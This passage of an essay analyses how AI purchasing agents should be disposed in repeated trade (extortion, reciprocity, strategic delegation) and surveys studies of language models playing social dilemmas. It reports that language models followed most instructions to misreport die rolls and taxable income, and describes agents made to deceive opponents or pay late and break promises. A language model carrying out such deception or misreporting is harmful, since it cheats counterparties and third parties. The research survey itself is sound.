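A firm sees its own flour bill but seldom learns what another agent would have paid, so it may not notice much difference between agents. It may also choose a product for its price or brand. The assumption that payoffs influence copying only weakly therefore seems realistic, though it means bad strategies could last for years. The models also assume that players copy others based on total earnings. If buyers instead chose agents by how often they beat the other side, selection would favour the extortionate winners in the 204-strategy contest.

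Mutation fits less well, because Stewart and Plotkin assume that each new strategy takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, whereas several companies may release new agents in the same month. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also tried a mutation rate of 5% and again found that cooperation could take hold in larger populations. Updates to agents also aren't random, since developers can test a strategy against likely counterparts before release. Ordinary code copies a rule exactly, so the fragility that Adami and Hintze found matters mainly for behaviour that a model learns and may lose in retraining.

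The assumption of a single population matters most. Buyers' agents mostly meet sellers' agents, and if different companies make them, a buyer's agent that extorts rarely meets another one that does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that with two separate populations, extortion could last in whichever one adapted more slowly. The faster side learns to cooperate because cooperating scores highest against a strategy that doesn't change. A large retailer that revises its purchasing agent once a year could therefore keep extorting suppliers whose software adjusts every week. If the same model acts for both buyers and suppliers, the two populations merge and extortionate agents meet one another again.

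Generosity also does less well in larger groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) reports that selection favoured generous players in groups of two, three and five, but not in groups of ten. A rule that works between one bakery chain and one mill may therefore fail among ten firms that share a warehouse, where a generous firm cannot respond only to the one that defected.

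## Choosing an agent's disposition for one user or for all users

In evolutionary models, strategies spread by copying and chance, but a company chooses its agent deliberately and can consider which agent the other company is likely to send. If the bakery chain expects the mill's agent to give way under pressure, it may want an agent that applies pressure. If it expects the mill's agent to retaliate, it probably won't want one that does. So the two companies are playing a game when they choose their agents, before the agents meet.

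### A delegate that cannot give way

Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", which explains why a principal might want a delegate that is unable to compromise. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so he has little reason to believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would leave him worse off than no deal. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

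An agent can commit a buyer to a maximum price, as the bet does. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot agree to a higher price. This helps the buyer only if the seller knows about the limit. The seller may also try to get around it. In the house example, the seller could offer the other party to the bet a small sum to cancel it. A flour mill facing a bakery's rigid purchasing agent could telephone the bakery's purchasing manager, so the agent's rule holds only if the manager upholds it.

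When both sides can bind themselves to an offer, the first to do so wins, because the other can only accept or walk away. But if they negotiate by post, each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling adds that a party with many other negotiations under way can commit more convincingly, because conceding in one would weaken its position in the rest. A retailer whose purchasing agent deals with two thousand suppliers has this advantage over a supplier with one big customer.

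Economists later developed this idea into a theory of strategic delegation. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, study principals who sign contracts with their delegates that everyone can see. They prove that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.)

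For example, suppose the bakery pays its agent only if the price of flour is $900 or less, and the mill pays its agent only if the price is $900 or more. Then $900 is the only price at which both agents earn anything. Contracts set at $830 or $970 would work just as well, so public contracts make an efficient deal possible but don't ensure that it is fair. Secret contracts have much less effect, because the mill cannot respond to instructions it doesn't know about.

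### Which agent to send

Suppose each company can send one of three agents. The extortioner enforces a factor of χ = 3, the reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, and the adaptive agent adjusts its behaviour to earn as much as it can against the agent it faces. The table gives the long-run average weekly payoffs when neither agent makes errors, with the bakery's payoff first.

| | Mill sends extortioner | Mill sends reciprocator | Mill sends adaptive agent |
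|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery sends extortioner** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3.73, 1.91 |
| **Bakery sends reciprocator** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Bakery sends adaptive agent** | 1.91, 3.73 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 (assumed) |

The last entry is an assumption because two agents that learn from each other might instead settle into mutual defection. In that case, with each earning 1, the best reply to each agent would stay the same. But the conclusions below about choosing in secret would change, because a reciprocator would earn more than an adaptive agent against an adaptive counterpart. The other entries for the adaptive agent assume it has finished learning.

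An extortioner earns 3.73 against an adaptive agent but only 1 against a reciprocator. The bakery should therefore send an extortioner if the mill sends an adaptive agent, and an adaptive agent if the mill sends an extortioner. If the mill sends a reciprocator, the bakery does equally well with a reciprocator or an adaptive agent. Neither company would gain by changing only its own choice if both send reciprocators, or if either company sends an extortioner and the other sends an adaptive agent.

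Each company therefore wants to commit first. If the bakery visibly commits to an extortioner, the mill's best reply is to adapt, and the bakery gets 3.73. If the mill has already committed to a reciprocator, an extortioner would earn the bakery only 1, so the bakery settles for 3. But if both companies commit to extortioners at the same time, each gets 1.

In this table, a reciprocator never earns more than an adaptive agent, and it earns less against an extortioner, so a company that chose its agent in secret would have no reason to prefer a reciprocator. A reciprocator has an advantage only when other companies can see it before they choose their own agents, because they will then not send an extortioner.

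Secrecy also lowers both companies' earnings in one equilibrium. If each sends an extortioner with probability 4/9 and an adaptive agent with probability 5/9, neither can gain by changing its own odds. Each averages about 2.52 a week instead of 3, and two extortioners meet in about a fifth of deals.

An agent benefits from committing first only if the other side gives way. The students who played against programs in Kiel and Hamburg often refused, and Hilbe and colleagues' strong extortioner averaged only 1.92. If 1.92 replaced 3.73, extortion would no longer be the best choice against any of the three agents. When D'Arcangelo and colleagues let people try to extort each other, the attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium and ended cooperation in the others. A delegate that often deals with people has another reason for restraint. People usually cooperate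 less with machines than with other people, but *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that fair agents closed this gap, while selfish and altruistic ones did not.

### Checking another agent's rule

A reciprocator deters extortion only if the other company can tell that it is a reciprocator. One way to show this is to let each agent read the other's program before they play, which game theorists call an open-source game. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate even in a single round. Neither company can gain by submitting different code, because the other company's program would then defect, and the company that switched would get a payoff of at most 1 instead of 3. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium when neither side can gain by switching to a different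 program.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. A practical agent has to judge what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models do this on 239 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

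An error rate of 12% to 16% is high for a decision about whom to trust, though newer models may do better. The question also doesn't test whether the model can tell a program that retaliates from one that doesn't, which is what a would-be extortioner most needs to know. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both cooperate with a steady cooperator, so a model can answer correctly without being able to distinguish them.

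The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Two agents each wrote a program for a ten-round game. After each game, they saw each other's code and the results and rewrote their programs, for ten games in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so cooperatively, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and a third group could deceive whenever it helped.

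The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when the agents had a record of its behavior. Readable code may therefore matter most at the start for two firms that trade every week.

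Transparency did not always protect cooperation, however. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. They also tested the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. In this game, agents that maximised their own score took over the population. Both games had only two players, with fully disclosed code, and the researchers did not use formal proofs of what the programs would do.

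Most commercial delegates would be harder to read than these programs, because their conduct comes from a language model's billions of numerical weights and from instructions that may contain trade secrets, such as the highest price the company will pay. A company could put the disposition in a short separate program that decides when to cooperate or retaliate, and leave the haggling to the language model. The payment platform, or secure hardware, could then certify that this program is running. This certification, called attestation, would let the mill check the bakery's rule without learning the bakery's top price.

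Attestation shows which program is running, but it doesn't rule out the purchasing manager delaying a payment by hand, so the mill would still have to compare the published rule with what happens. Attestation also helps extortioners, because it lets them prove that their agent cannot relent, which is what Schelling's buyer wanted. The mill could publish and attest its own rule of refusing to cooperate with any extortionate program. If it does this before the bakery commits, the bakery has nothing to gain from extortion.

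### One default for both sides

A developer faces a different choice from a bakery or a mill. If its agent acts for many buyers and sellers, copies with the same default disposition will often deal with each other. Two extortioners earn their users 1 each, while two reciprocators earn 3 each. Neither extortioner can earn the 3.73 that might tempt a single user to choose extortion, because the other doesn't give way.

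The developer could set different defaults for different roles, such as extortion for buyers and adaptation for sellers. Buyers would then average 3.73 and sellers 1.91. A firm that bought as often as it sold would average 2.82, still less than 3. Firms that mostly sell would have good reason to use another developer's agent.

A developer that changes its agents' default disposition changes what a large part of the market does, which suggests that it should choose the rule it would want all agents to follow. People often ask "what if everyone did that?" as a moral test of one person's conduct, even though everyone else will go on as before. When a developer asks it about a default, the answer also helps predict what will happen.

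The difference between choosing for one user and choosing for all users is clearest with forgiveness. When each move has a 1% chance of error, a user whose counterparts all play the generous χ = 2 strategy gains only 0.03 a round by playing it instead of tit-for-tat. But a developer that switches all its users from tit-for-tat to the generous strategy raises their average payoff against one another from 2.25 to 2.93 a round.

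A disposition can pass the test and still be a poor default. Without errors, unconditional cooperators also earn 3 from one another, but they earn nothing from an outsider that always defects. A good default has to do well against its own copies and acceptably against other agents. The test also ignores third parties, so a default that led agents to collude could still pass it.

A developer that tests its agent only against copies may not learn how the agent treats anyone else. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,950 games played by five commercial language models. In each game, six players could pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool missed its target, they might lose all the money they had kept. When copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about an equal share of the target whenever there was any risk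 of loss. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk and paying could only cost them money, so their success with copies came largely from a fixed habit. In mixed groups, one player that stopped paying in the last round could make the group miss the target if the others paid exactly equal shares.

### Rival developers

The argument is weaker for a developer with a small share of the market. Suppose a share *s* of its users' deals are with its own agents, and every other agent adapts, which is the best case for extortion. An extortionate default then averages

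s + (41/11)(1 − s),

which is more than 3 only if *s* is below 4/15, or about 27%. With random matching, *s* is the developer's market share. A developer with 10% of the market could earn its users about 3.45 by extorting, while rival developers' users would average 2.89. But if the other agents reciprocate, the extortioner's users average 1 however small the developer is.

A large developer has a reason not to let its agents extort others, even if it cares only about its own users. A small developer has that reason only if its rivals' agents refuse to give in to extortion. Large developers could make reciprocity worthwhile across the market by publishing firm defaults.

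### Users who want a tougher agent

Even a well-chosen default may not last if users can change it. If the default is to reciprocate, a user who switches to extortion lowers their own average from 3 to 1. If the default is to adapt, the first users to switch gain 0.73 a week at other users' expense. Reciprocity is the safer default because users who want more have no reason to abandon it.

Its weak point is that users can switch from reciprocators to adaptive agents. As long as nobody extorts, a user loses nothing by switching and may find the adaptive agent easier to work with. But once more than about 73% of agents are adaptive, the same threshold as for unconditional cooperators, extortion again earns more than reciprocity. A market could therefore drift towards adaptive agents without anyone noticing until an extortioner arrived.

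Customers might also switch to whichever developer sells the toughest agent. This is likely if they judge an agent by whether it does better than their suppliers, and less likely if they compare their earnings with those of other buyers in a market where most agents retaliate.

Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated a market in which agents copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, because whoever contributes less than the rest of the group earns more than they do. As a result, groups reached their target less often. In a population of thirty that mixed at random, copying favoured a model that contributed exactly an equal share, provided the risk of loss was moderate or high.

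### How people choose delegates

People can prefer tough representatives. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, with 630 students in a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each student had €40 and could pay part of it into a common account over ten rounds. If a group's payments averaged less than €20 per person, everyone in it had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. In some sessions, six students played for themselves. In others, eighteen students formed six "countries" of three, and one student from each country played for all three. The students played three games, and the countries could replace their representatives after the first and second.

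In the first game, when a computer picked the representatives at random, 33% of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60% of the groups of six. Voters then tended to keep representatives who had paid less. Voters re-elected a selfish representative 42 times, and the representative stayed selfish in 34 of those cases. Across all sessions, fair players made up for selfish players' missing payments in 73 of 135 games, and the selfish players earned more.

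Milinski and colleagues call this extortion because the selfish players got others to pay more. They suggest that people tolerated it because they risked losing all their remaining money if they resisted, whereas a player who resists in a prisoner's dilemma loses fairly little. Not everyone wanted an extortioner. Students who pledged to be selfish gave 71% of their votes to others who did the same, but those who pledged to be fair gave 79% of theirs to fair candidates.

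Later experiments with artificial delegates seemed to show the opposite. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same game with groups of six. When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 when each person picked one of five ready-made agents and 7 of 8 when people set their agent's rules themselves. People could not change their agents during the game, which the researchers think helped by stopping them from abandoning a good plan when others disappointed them.

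These are small numbers. If delegating made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) followed up with 460 people in groups of four and a 50% risk of loss. People's agents paid something in more rounds than people did when playing for themselves, but delegating did not make groups more successful. When players could choose among five amounts in each round, 91% of the groups without delegates reached the target, and significantly fewer of those with delegates did. Groups with delegates often paid too much or too little.

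In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment, 41% of the people who set their own agent's rules had it pay more when others paid less, while only 10% had it reciprocate. An extortioner can exploit an agent that makes up for others' shortfalls. If people programmed purchasing agents in the same way, many of those agents would resemble the adaptive agent in the table.

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), by Celso de Melo and colleagues, also provides evidence from five experiments that programming makes people more cooperative. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans played a ten-round dilemma in groups of four. Each had to decide whether to run a car's air conditioning when the car stopped, which was comfortable but used energy. Half decided on the spot, and half programmed a self-driving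 car in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, apparently because they paid less attention to immediate comfort. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the difference persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game, and also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

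### When delegation makes people less honest

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a large effect in the other direction. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them. The share who chose honest reporting depended on how they instructed the machine.

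| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating feel less like people's own act, because they could get the machine to cheat without saying how. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language instead, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human and machine agents for it about equally often.

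Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully in the die task and in another task about reporting taxable income, even though obeying earned them money. Four language models, all now old, obeyed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions, usually reduced cheating more than general reminders about fairness did. In a separate study, people chose agents based on the agents' past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest one if it was a machine.

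These experiments conflict partly because the stakes differed. People who cheated in the die task risked nothing, while a player who paid too little into the common account could lose everything along with the group. The way people gave instructions probably mattered too. De Melo's programmers had to state what the car would do, and in the die task, people who wrote explicit rules cheated far less than those who used the dial. But the form of instruction can't explain all of the conflict, since writing rules still lowered honesty from 95% to 75%.

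Milinski's and Fernández Domingos's results are harder to reconcile, because both experiments used a shared target with a 90% risk of loss. One difference is that Milinski's representatives were people who could change course in every round while their voters watched, and they needed those voters to re-elect them. Fernández Domingos's artificial delegates followed a fixed plan and did not face re-election. Purchasing agents share features of both, because their rules stay fixed during a deal but the company can replace them afterwards if it dislikes the results.

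None of these experiments let people choose between reciprocal and extortionate agents for repeated trade between two firms. The closest parallel in such trade is how a purchasing manager sets up an agent. With a dial marked "maximise savings", the manager can have the agent pay late and break promises without telling it to, much as people could with the profit setting in the die task. With a form, the manager would have to state openly when the agent may pay late and how it should respond if the supplier doesn't honour a quote.

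## How language models play repeated games

A language model's training gives an agent a disposition even when its user doesn't specify one. If a purchasing manager never tells an agent how to treat suppliers, the model's habits determine whether the agent retaliates or lets it pass when a flour mill fails to honor a quote.

In an early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 play simple two-player games. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination, according to a summary in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). Newer models are no longer notably poor at coordination. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Affonso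 tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the coordination games, every model matched the other player's choice in 62% to 85% of rounds. The models also scored similarly in auctions and other competitive games, but they differed greatly in how much they cooperated.

### Cooperation without instructions

The prompts in Affonso's experiments contained the rules, the payoffs and the history of play, but no instructions about what kind of player to be. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the moves. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. Sixteen mostly smaller models played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies, once in each condition.

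Ten of the games involved cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Across the ten, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

The table gives results for eight of the models. Its last two columns show the average score a counterpart would get per round in a long prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the model kept to its two response rates.

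| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other side cooperates | After the other side defects | Payoff from always cooperating with it | Payoff from always defecting against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
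| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

These payoffs are rough because the response rates combine ten different games, but they show which models give a counterpart a reason to cooperate. Always cooperating with Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash earns more than twice as much as always defecting. Defecting earns more against DeepSeek R1, because the model cooperates only half the time after its counterpart cooperates and more than a fifth of the time after its counterpart defects. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more often after a defection than after cooperation, so it rewards suppliers for breaking their quotes. GPT-5 Nano almost always defects.

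The models' overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable, because a reciprocal model cooperates less when its opponents defect more. Of the moves Affonso counted, 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 69% of GPT-5 Nano's came right after the opponent defected. This difference can't explain the gap in cooperation between these two models, since GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even after its opponent did. But differences in how often opponents defected may explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's smaller and larger models, which Affonso suggests comes from their capability.

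### Changes between versions

Comparisons among the smaller models are fairer because they all faced the same range of opponents. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's became more cooperative, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash.

Neither trend held among the larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7% of rounds, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. If a bakery chain upgrades its purchasing agent, the new version could treat suppliers quite differently, and the effect of the last upgrade is a poor guide to the effect of the next. These figures show how widely models can differ, but they don't show how today's agents behave, because developers have since released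 newer models.

### One defection, and the last round

Twenty of the 25 models cooperated less than 10% of the time immediately after a defection, and none cooperated more than about a quarter of the time. A mill that breaks one quote should therefore expect most of these models to retaliate.

It is less clear whether the relationship would then recover. Affonso calls Google's Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they cooperate after fewer than 3% of defections. But tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection, so it would also count as a grudge-holder by this measure. Affonso's response rates don't show whether a model resumes cooperating once its opponent does, because they combine rounds after the opponent has resumed cooperating with rounds in which nobody had defected.

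The models also differed in the last round, when defection can no longer bring retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 56% to 57%, so the known endpoint did not reduce its cooperation. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude models may have learned to value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end.

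The difference hardly matters in an ongoing supply arrangement, but it does in a contract with a fixed end date. In the last week of such a contract, Claude Opus 4.6 would give up 2 points whenever its counterpart cooperated, and a mill dealing with Gemini 3 Pro should insist on payment in advance for the last delivery.

When the smaller models bargained over how to divide a sum, they demanded between 32% and 51% of it on average, and the models that cooperated more in other games did not demand less.

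### What an exploiter would earn

A model's responses to its own last move and its opponent's help show whether it is exploitable. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, measured these responses in seven tournaments. Most of the tournaments mixed language models with ten fixed strategies, and in all seven the higher-scoring players gained copies over five phases. Each round had a known chance of being the last, and the models were prompted to maximise their total score.

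In one tournament, three small models from different developers played one another, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated a memory-one strategy for each model from its moves. The table lists each strategy's four probabilities in the usual order, and the last three columns show the average score a counterpart would get in a long game if the model kept to those probabilities.

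| Model | Measured strategy | Always cooperate with it | Extort it, χ = 3 | Always defect against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | (0.99, 0.63, 0.65, 0.40) | 2.94 | 3.02 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | (1.00, 0.47, 0.32, 0.16) | 2.96 | 2.15 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (0.99, 0.09, 0.16, 0.15) | 2.86 | 1.58 | 1.57 |

Claude 3 Haiku was too forgiving. It failed both of Akin's inequalities, and a counterpart would earn slightly more by extorting it or always defecting than by cooperating. Its user would average 1.67 against the extortioner and 0.49 against the constant defector. The other two models satisfied both inequalities, and a counterpart would earn much less by exploiting them than by cooperating.

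These payoffs are calculations, since neither Payne and Alloui-Cros nor Affonso used an extortionate opponent. A model given the match history might stop forgiving a counterpart that keeps defecting. It might also learn to give in, as students did in Wang and colleagues' long games when they knew they faced a program. A developer would have to test the model against an extortionate opponent to find out how it responds.

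In the tournament, Claude 3 Haiku grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. Forgiveness probably did Claude little harm because most of its opponents tended to cooperate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which forgave least of the three, finished with six copies.

The models also responded differently to a short horizon. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves, compared with 85.2% when the chance was 10%. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and had disappeared from the population by the third phase. A 25% chance of another round is too low for any threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation, so Gemini's response was better for its user. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so chance may have affected which players survived.

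Another tournament put a random player back into the population in each phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash then cooperated after 11% of the rounds in which it had been exploited, up from 3.4% when the random player was not put back, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 15.5% to 23.4%. Forgiving a random player gains nothing, so if its presence made the models more forgiving, they may have responded to it as if it were a cooperative partner that makes mistakes.

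### Payoff units and language

Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change a game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models play the same way when payoffs are scaled. They multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages. Each of the five models played copies of itself.

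| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The largest changes came at very small payoffs, where Grok 4.20 mostly defected, although it mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. A purchasing agent built on such a model might treat a supplier differently depending on whether the software expresses gains per gram or per truckload.

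Sensitivity to scale also varied with language, and English prompts produced the largest swings in four of the five models. Comparisons between languages are less reliable because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. An earlier study of three older models, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), also found that the prompt's language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

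Han and colleagues compared each player's moves with four textbook strategies, including tit-for-tat. In most games, the moves matched none of the four exactly, and about 95% of the games they labelled tit-for-tat were only approximate matches. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its counterpart's. A reciprocal agent would respond mainly to its counterpart's last move, so habit may explain part of what looks like reciprocity.

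### Prompted attitudes

A one-line instruction did not reliably change these habits when Han and colleagues tested it. They gave every player either a cooperative or a selfish persona, and the effect varied by model and payoff scale. At all but the two smallest payoff scales, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by 21 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, compared with the selfish one, but lowered it by 30 points in Grok 4.20 and 68 in Qwen3. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona.

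The researchers did not establish why. One possible reason is that their prompt described the game as a criminal interrogation. A suspect who is "cooperative" with the police confesses, but in the prisoner's dilemma, confessing means defecting against the other suspect. An instruction to be cooperative can be just as ambiguous in business, where an agent might apply it to its user, to the supplier or to both.

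Willis and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes, then used evolutionary game theory to test which of the resulting strategies succeed over time. According to Leon and colleagues' summary, aggressive agents did better with GPT-4o than with Claude, while the two models gave similar results for the other attitudes. This suggests that an instruction to be aggressive might spread through a market where most agents run on one model but die out where most run on another.

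In Leon and colleagues' own experiment, some models largely ignored their personas. The researchers gave four small open models twenty detailed characters, from a trusting student to a vengeful young man, and had them play 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini. Phi-4 and Ministral cooperated in every round of most sessions, while two Gemma models varied more. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of all rounds. A user who asked for a tough agent built on Phi-4 might get one that cooperates in every round.

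### The same instruction in another format

The layout of an instruction can matter more than its meaning. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They wrote the instruction as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph.

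Cooperation differed across formats by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A developer that tested only DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that layout doesn't matter.

The effect of format is even more striking when GPT-5.2 plays an opponent that always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, which is the full difference between defecting every time (5 points a round) and cooperating every time (3 points). So, given the same instruction, it defected in almost every round with the table and almost never with the paragraph. With the bulleted list, it defected in roughly a quarter of the rounds.

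Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while presenting the history of play differently usually changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 percentage points. At least for this game, developers should worry more about how they write an agent's instructions than about how they format its record of past play.

Models may also recognise the game from their training data. Much has been written about the prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may be recognisable even when the moves are called J and F. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall cannot explain their results, because matches ended at random and models from different developers had never played each other in the published literature. They also point out that the models played in distinct styles even though their training probably covered much of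 the same material.

This is reasonable evidence that the models were not reciting a single memorised answer. But it doesn't show that a model would behave the same way when ordering flour, where no payoff table marks a late payment as a defection. A model that retaliates reliably in a textbook game may still fail to notice that a supplier has been overstating its stock for months.

### What a cooperation rate tells a developer

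A very low cooperation rate is informative because no supplier can build a relationship with a model that cooperates 2% of the time even with partners that have just cooperated. A change in the rate after an update is also a useful warning, provided the developer keeps the opponents and prompts the same.

A high cooperation rate is much less informative, because it doesn't show how the model treats a counterpart that defects. In the tournament between small models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 95.8% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. A developer comparing only these rates would see almost no difference, though only Claude's measured strategy rewards constant defection.

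Averages across a group can also mislead. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine open models repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. But individual cooperation rates varied far less among its agents than among the people. On one network, the standard deviation was 7 percentage points for the agents and 17 for the people. The agents also responded to their neighbours' choices differently from the way people did.

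A model's cooperation rate also depends on the agents it plays with. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 104 agents play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Without any agents that always defected, agents running GPT-5.5 cooperated 95.4% of the time. Adding five that always defected reduced the rate to 83.0%. The defectors' own moves count towards that figure, but they would have lowered it only to about 91%. The rest of the fall came from the other agents cooperating less. The overall rate doesn't show whether they did so only with the defectors or also with one another. Retaliating against the defectors would protect users, but if the agents also cooperated less with one another, a few bad suppliers would be costing everyone else money.

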